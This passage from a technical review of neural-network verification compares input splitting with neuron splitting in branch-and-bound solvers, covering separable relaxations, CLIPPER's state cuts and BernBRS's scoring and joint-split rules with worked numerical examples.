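On the peaks problem, the full-space run took about 190 times as long as the reduced-space search. It spent 84 seconds processing one large problem, while the reduced-space search processed 207 small ones in less than half a second. The full-space run finished in one iteration without splitting, so branching on too many variables did not cause its slowness.

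In the fermentation runs, the full-space search needed almost three times as many iterations, and each took about twice as long. The compressor problem is the only one where the search seems to have grown out of control, with over 10,000 times as many iterations and still no solution.

Even there, the choice of branching variable may not be the only cause. MAiNGO bisects the longest edge, which is a poor choice when the variables include both large flow rates and tanh values between -1 and 1, unless the solver rescales them. The relaxed problems also differ. An experiment could separate these effects by keeping the full-space relaxation and splitting only the inputs.

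Schweidtmann and Mitsos also varied the size of the peaks network while keeping its two inputs. With one hidden layer, MAiNGO solved the reduced-space problem in under 10 seconds even with 700 neurons. BARON's times followed no clear pattern, and it failed to finish with 60 or 80 neurons but did well with 700. With 20 neurons per layer, MAiNGO's time grew roughly exponentially as the number of layers rose from one to six. A reduced-space solver never branches on the extra neurons, but it still needs more or smaller boxes if the relaxations get looser with depth.

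### Separable relaxations

In *Relaxation via Separable Estimators*, Zha, Villanueva and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this looseness. They credit reduced-space formulations with limiting the exponential growth of the search tree, but point out that McCormick relaxations can become weak when a function has many intermediate operations, which can lead to the cluster problem.

Their alternative bounds a function above and below by sums in which each term depends on only one input. The terms don't have to be convex, so they can follow bends that a McCormick relaxation would have to cut straight across. The solver can still minimize such a sum easily by minimizing each term separately.

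For example, take tanh(x₁ + x₂) with both inputs in [-1, 0], where tanh is convex. The rules in the paper give

tanh(x₁) + tanh(x₂) ≤ tanh(x₁ + x₂) ≤ (tanh(2x₁) + tanh(2x₂))/2.

The upper bound is exact whenever x₁ = x₂. The lower bound is exact when either input is 0, but at x₁ = x₂ = -1 it gives -1.523, while the true value is -0.964. A sum of one-variable terms cannot represent how the two inputs act together.

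In practice, Zha and colleagues represent each term by constant or linear pieces. With ten inputs and ten pieces per input, each sum has 100 pieces, while a grid with the same resolution would have 10 billion boxes. The pieces therefore provide some of the benefit of input splitting without creating separate subproblems, but they can't replace the splits needed to capture interactions between inputs.

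In numerical tests that included neural networks, these relaxations could be consistently tighter than McCormick relaxations, but they took longer to compute. Tighter relaxations should reduce the number of boxes in a search. Zha and colleagues say further work is needed to find out when searching fewer boxes makes up for the extra time per box.

### What counts as an input

The input dimension depends on the property as well as the network. A contraction proof considers a state and a small displacement from it, so the planar quadrotor's six inputs become twelve. Unknown disturbances, such as wind, add more. When a verifier is used to plan control actions, the current state is fixed and the future actions are the inputs, so two controls over ten time steps make 20 inputs.

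Analyzing a controller over more time steps doesn't have to add inputs to the network. Albool and Shoukry analyzed HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 17 state variables, over as many as 20 time steps. They approximated the robot's motion at each step with a linear function and merged it with the controller, which gave a network with 40 layers but only 17 inputs. Their results apply to this approximation and guarantee nothing about the original simulator.

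The widths of the input ranges matter too. In one set of tests, Albool and Shoukry kept wide ranges for the robot's pitch, pitch rate and forward speed, and made the other 14 ranges a quarter as wide relative to typical sensor errors. If a typical error in any sensor has the same effect on a neuron, bisecting one of the three wide inputs narrows the neuron's interval by 7.7%, compared with 2.9% when all 17 ranges are wide. This cut narrows the interval about as much as it would if the network had only six or seven inputs, all with equal effect.

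A property may also fix most of the inputs, but this doesn't always make the problem low-dimensional. Albool and Shoukry tested a language classifier by letting one word in a sentence vary and fixing the others. They worked with a polynomial-activation copy of the classifier's last part. In this copy, 312 numbers represent the free word, however long the sentence is, and that is still far too many inputs to bisect each one. Across 43 sentences, they proved that 6,320 of 6,321 candidate words left the copy's classification unchanged.

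An image property can have a single input even though every pixel changes. Suppose an unknown brightness shift t is added to every pixel value in a photograph. The verifier can add a linear layer before the network to compute all the pixels from t. Bisecting t once then halves every first-layer interval, even if the classifier itself takes 3,072 inputs.

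## Can one search use both kinds of split?

A verifier can bisect an input at one step of branch and bound and split a neuron at the next, as *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* noted in 2019. To do this well, it needs a score that ranks both kinds of split on one scale. It also needs a way to store subproblems that combine an input box with constraints from neuron splits.

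The score matters because small differences compound. Suppose the bound is 1 short of a proof and every split raises it by 0.1 in both halves. The search then needs ten levels of splits and ends with 1,024 leaves. If every split raises the bound by 0.05, the search needs 20 levels and ends with about a million leaves. By the same reasoning, a split into k parts must raise the bound log₂(k) times as much as a bisection to end with the same number of leaves. For five parts, that is about 2.3 times as much.

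The number of subproblems is only a proxy for verification time. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) defines the ideal split as the one that minimizes total bounding time, and notes that the number of subproblems often approximates this well. But the two sometimes differ widely. When Zhou and colleagues used split and output constraints to tighten hidden neurons' intervals, a stability benchmark needed 96% fewer subproblems but only 27% less time. On a benchmark of networks for computer systems, the number of subproblems fell by 52% but the time rose by 80%. Both searches split only inputs. In a joint search, the time per subproblem could vary even more, because an input split usually triggers a full propagation, while a neuron split may update a single interval.

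### Storing boxes and constraints together

A subproblem in a joint search consists of an input box, a list of split constraints and an interval for each neuron. Earlier constraints stay valid after either kind of split, so both resulting subproblems inherit them.

The two kinds of split can also make each other more effective. In the running example, h = tanh(2s) - 2 tanh(s) with two inputs in [-1, 1], suppose the verifier has already split 2s at 0. In the part with s ≥ 0, the constraint alone cannot shrink the input box. If the verifier then bisects x₁, the constraint forces x₂ ≥ 0 in the half where x₁ ≤ 0, so the box shrinks to a quarter of the original square.

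Zhou and colleagues measured this effect in their input-splitting search, where the constraints come from the output bound. On the stability benchmark, shrinking each box before splitting it removed 35% of the subproblems, while splitting first and then shrinking both halves removed 53%. Their method also accepts constraints from a neuron split at any point p, so a joint search could use the same code, but they run the input and neuron searches separately.

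### CLIPPER also cuts intermediate states

*Closing the Loop*, by Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, combines the two searches in CLIPPER, an algorithm that verifies a controller together with the system it steers. CLIPPER represents the control loop as one graph, with a copy of the controller and the equations of motion for each time step. The graph's inputs are the initial state and any disturbances.

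CLIPPER can split an input, a neuron's pre-activation or a coordinate of the state at a later step, such as a vehicle's heading at step 15. Earlier steps affect later ones only through the state, so splitting a state coordinate narrows its range in the controller's inputs at that step and in every equation that uses it. CLIPPER then recomputes the ranges of the later states from this narrower range.

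CLIPPER scores each quantity it could cut with a rule called MUNI, which uses a backward pass to compute the gradient of the output bound with respect to that quantity. It then cuts the quantity with the largest absolute gradient.

To test the state cuts, Akinwande and colleagues compared CLIPPER with a version that could cut only the inputs. Both stopped at 96 subproblems:

| System | Controller | Time with input cuts only | Time with state cuts | Reduction in final volume |
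|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, 4 state variables | 500 ReLUs | 86.1 s | 107.9 s | 1.4 times |
| Attitude control, 6 state variables | 3 layers of 64 sigmoids | 2,272 s | 2,619 s | 1.7 times |

The volume measures the set CLIPPER computes for the last time step, so smaller is better. If the set shrinks equally in every direction, each side becomes about 8% shorter. The state cuts took 25% and 15% longer, and the experiment doesn't show what input splitting would have achieved with the extra time.

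This experiment tests only state cuts, because MUNI never selected a neuron to cut on any of the 12 benchmark problems. Akinwande and colleagues explain that the controllers are small and most of the error comes from the equations of motion. On the unicycle problem, only 7 of the 500 ReLUs had an undecided phase in the first pass.

CLIPPER solved 10 of the 12 problems, more than any other tool in the comparison. No tool solved the other two, which have sigmoid and tanh controllers. Neuron cuts might have helped on those two, but MUNI did not try any.

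Another test used an emergency braking system with a convolutional network. Earlier work had divided the system's state space into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 undecided. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of those. Akinwande and colleagues expect the rest to need neuron cuts as well, but MUNI selected none in this test either.

### BernBRS scores inputs against neurons

Albool and Shoukry built BernBRS to find which inputs in a box lead to a chosen set of outputs. It computes an inner set, whose inputs all lead to those outputs, and an outer set, which contains every input that does. The networks' activations are Bernstein polynomials, usually of degree 9, with coefficients learned separately for each neuron. Like tanh and GeLU, they are smooth and have no linear phases.

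BernBRS encloses each activation between two parallel lines with the slope of the chord. The upper and lower bounds on the output then have the same input coefficients, so the distance between them is the same at every input. That distance is exactly the sum of

θ_j = |coefficient of neuron j's output| × (relaxation gap of neuron j)

over all neurons. This sum tells BernBRS how much of the total gap each neuron contributes.

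Since halving an interval roughly quarters the gap, the score for splitting neuron j is ¾θ_j. If input i accounts for a share S_ji of the width of neuron j's interval, bisecting that input multiplies the width by 1 - S_ji/2. The input's score is therefore

Σ θ_j [1 - (1 - S_ji/2)²], summed over all neurons.

BernBRS estimates the shares layer by layer and makes the cut with the highest score.

Both rules can be tried on the running example with ten inputs. The chord-slope lines give θ = 0.565 for the neuron 2s and 0.327 for the neuron s. For the gradient, the table uses the coefficients that the least-area lines give:

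| Cut at 0 | Absolute gradient | BernBRS score | Proves h > -0.58 with the best lines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 2s | 0.58 | 0.42 | Yes |
| Neuron s | 1.63 | 0.25 | No |
| One input | 0.05 | 0.09 | No |

The gradient favors s because its output weight is larger. The BernBRS score also accounts for the much looser relaxation of tanh(2s), and it picks the only cut in the table that proves the property. With a single input, its score would rise to 0.67 and BernBRS would bisect the input instead, which also proves the property.

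A gradient measures how strongly a quantity affects the bound, but not how much curvature a split removes. For example, two GeLU neurons might have the same output weight but pre-activation intervals of [5, 10] and [-1, 1]. The first has a slope of about 1 and almost no relaxation gap, while the second has a chord slope of 0.5 and a gap of 0.34. Ranking by gradient puts the first neuron ahead, even though splitting it gains almost nothing. The gradient also depends on units, as the longest-edge rule does.

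The BernBRS score has other weaknesses. It does not account for how a neuron's split constraint might tighten other neurons, and it counts the error of both lines even when a proof needs only the lower output bound. It also relies on the factor-of-four law, which can fail on wide intervals.

### Splitting many neurons at once

When a neuron has the highest score, BernBRS usually tries to split several neurons together. It relies on a sum of many inputs rarely coming close to its extremes. Suppose 3,072 inputs contribute equally to a first-layer neuron and vary uniformly and independently. The pre-activation's standard deviation is then 1/192 of the width of its interval, so the range within four standard deviations of the mean covers 1/24 of the interval. Bisecting the interval would leave each half 12 times as wide as that range.

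The joint split works as follows:

1. Sample inputs from the box and compute the mean and standard deviation of each neuron's pre-activation. The central interval extends four standard deviations on either side of the mean.
2. Rank the neurons by score and take the shortest list that accounts for 80% of the total. Drop any neuron whose central interval is at least half as wide as its full interval.
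3. Create one subproblem in which the first neuron is below its central interval and another in which it is above.
4. Keep the first neuron in its central interval and do the same with the second, then continue down the list. In the last subproblem, every neuron is in its central interval.

This gives at most 2p + 1 subproblems for p neurons, whereas cutting every neuron into three parts independently would give 3^p. For 20 neurons, that is 41 subproblems instead of about 3.5 billion. The count is lower because later neurons stay uncut whenever an earlier one is outside its central interval, so those subproblems can have much looser bounds than the last one, where every neuron is in its central interval.

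Albool and Shoukry tested BernBRS on image classifiers with two to four layers of 100 to 500 neurons. The target was the half of each input box where the network favored the label most strongly. BernBRS certified between 2% and 85% of the target's volume, averaged over three images per network. The baseline, which split only inputs and used linear bound propagation, certified nothing in any of the 108 runs. It had about the same amount of time and typically made 4,095 splits, compared with about 400 for BernBRS.

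Those 4,095 splits are enough to halve only 12 of at least 784 inputs once each, so the baseline's failure is unsurprising. The comparison also doesn't isolate the choice of split, because BernBRS has an extra backward pass to discard inputs that cannot reach the target. BernBRS also did worse on wider networks. On one kind of CIFAR-10 network, its certified share fell from 25% with 100 neurons per layer to 2% with 500.

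On the simulated running robot, which has 17 inputs, 99.6% of the splits were input splits, and joint splits occurred in only 19 of 200 runs. A first-layer neuron can pass the width test in step 2 only if the network has more than 21 inputs. BernBRS therefore switched to input splits in low dimension without a separate rule for doing so.

### How much carries over to tanh, sigmoid and GeLU

Computing the scores requires only parallel lines, which a verifier can draw around any of these activations. But these lines can be loose. In the running example, they give a lower bound of -1.005, compared with -0.778 for the least-area lines and -0.597 for the best ones. A verifier could use parallel lines to score the cuts and tighter lines to bound the subproblems.

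The scores would also be less accurate in some cases. Cutting tanh at 0 on [-2, 2] only halves the gap between the parallel lines, but the score is based on a reduction of three quarters. For GeLU on [-5, 5], the score for a cut at 0 is too low, because the cut removes almost the whole gap. The score for input cuts is too high for that neuron. Narrowing the interval by 10%, to [-5, 4], reduces the gap by 11% rather than the 19% used in the score. The rule would therefore bisect inputs too often on networks with many wide GeLU intervals.

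The backward pass in BernBRS inverts activations that only rise or only fall. Sigmoid and tanh always rise, so the backward pass would work for them directly. GeLU falls until about z = -0.75 and rises after that, so splitting there would make it invertible on each part.

The joint split is harder to transfer because BernBRS measures success by volume. If a pre-activation is roughly normally distributed, each part outside the central interval contains about 0.003% of the inputs. BernBRS can leave such a part undecided with almost no effect on its result, but a robustness proof has to cover it. Worst-case inputs are often there, since an attack tends to push many pixels in the direction that makes misclassification more likely.

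In the running example with 100 inputs, the central interval for 2s is [-0.46, 0.46], and the minimum of h is far outside it, at 2s = 2. The joint split produces five parts, and the best lines prove h > -0.58 on all of them, though cutting 2s once at 0 needs only two parts. BernBRS processes the parts with the largest volume first, so if the property were false near the minimum, BernBRS would reach that region late.

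The robot controller and the image classifiers were also trained in ways that make them easier to verify. In one of the two kinds of image classifier, every activation had a slope between 0.025 and 0.4, while tanh and GeLU can be much steeper. Errors grow more slowly through activations with small slopes, so results might be worse on ordinary networks.

Another option is to use the output bound as the common score. GenBaB's BBPS already estimates the bound after a neuron cut, and trial bounding does the same for an input cut, so a verifier could compare the estimated bounds on the worse half of each cut. In the running example with the best lines, this comparison correctly picks 2s. For an image, the verifier would first need a shortlist of inputs, because trying every input takes thousands of estimates.
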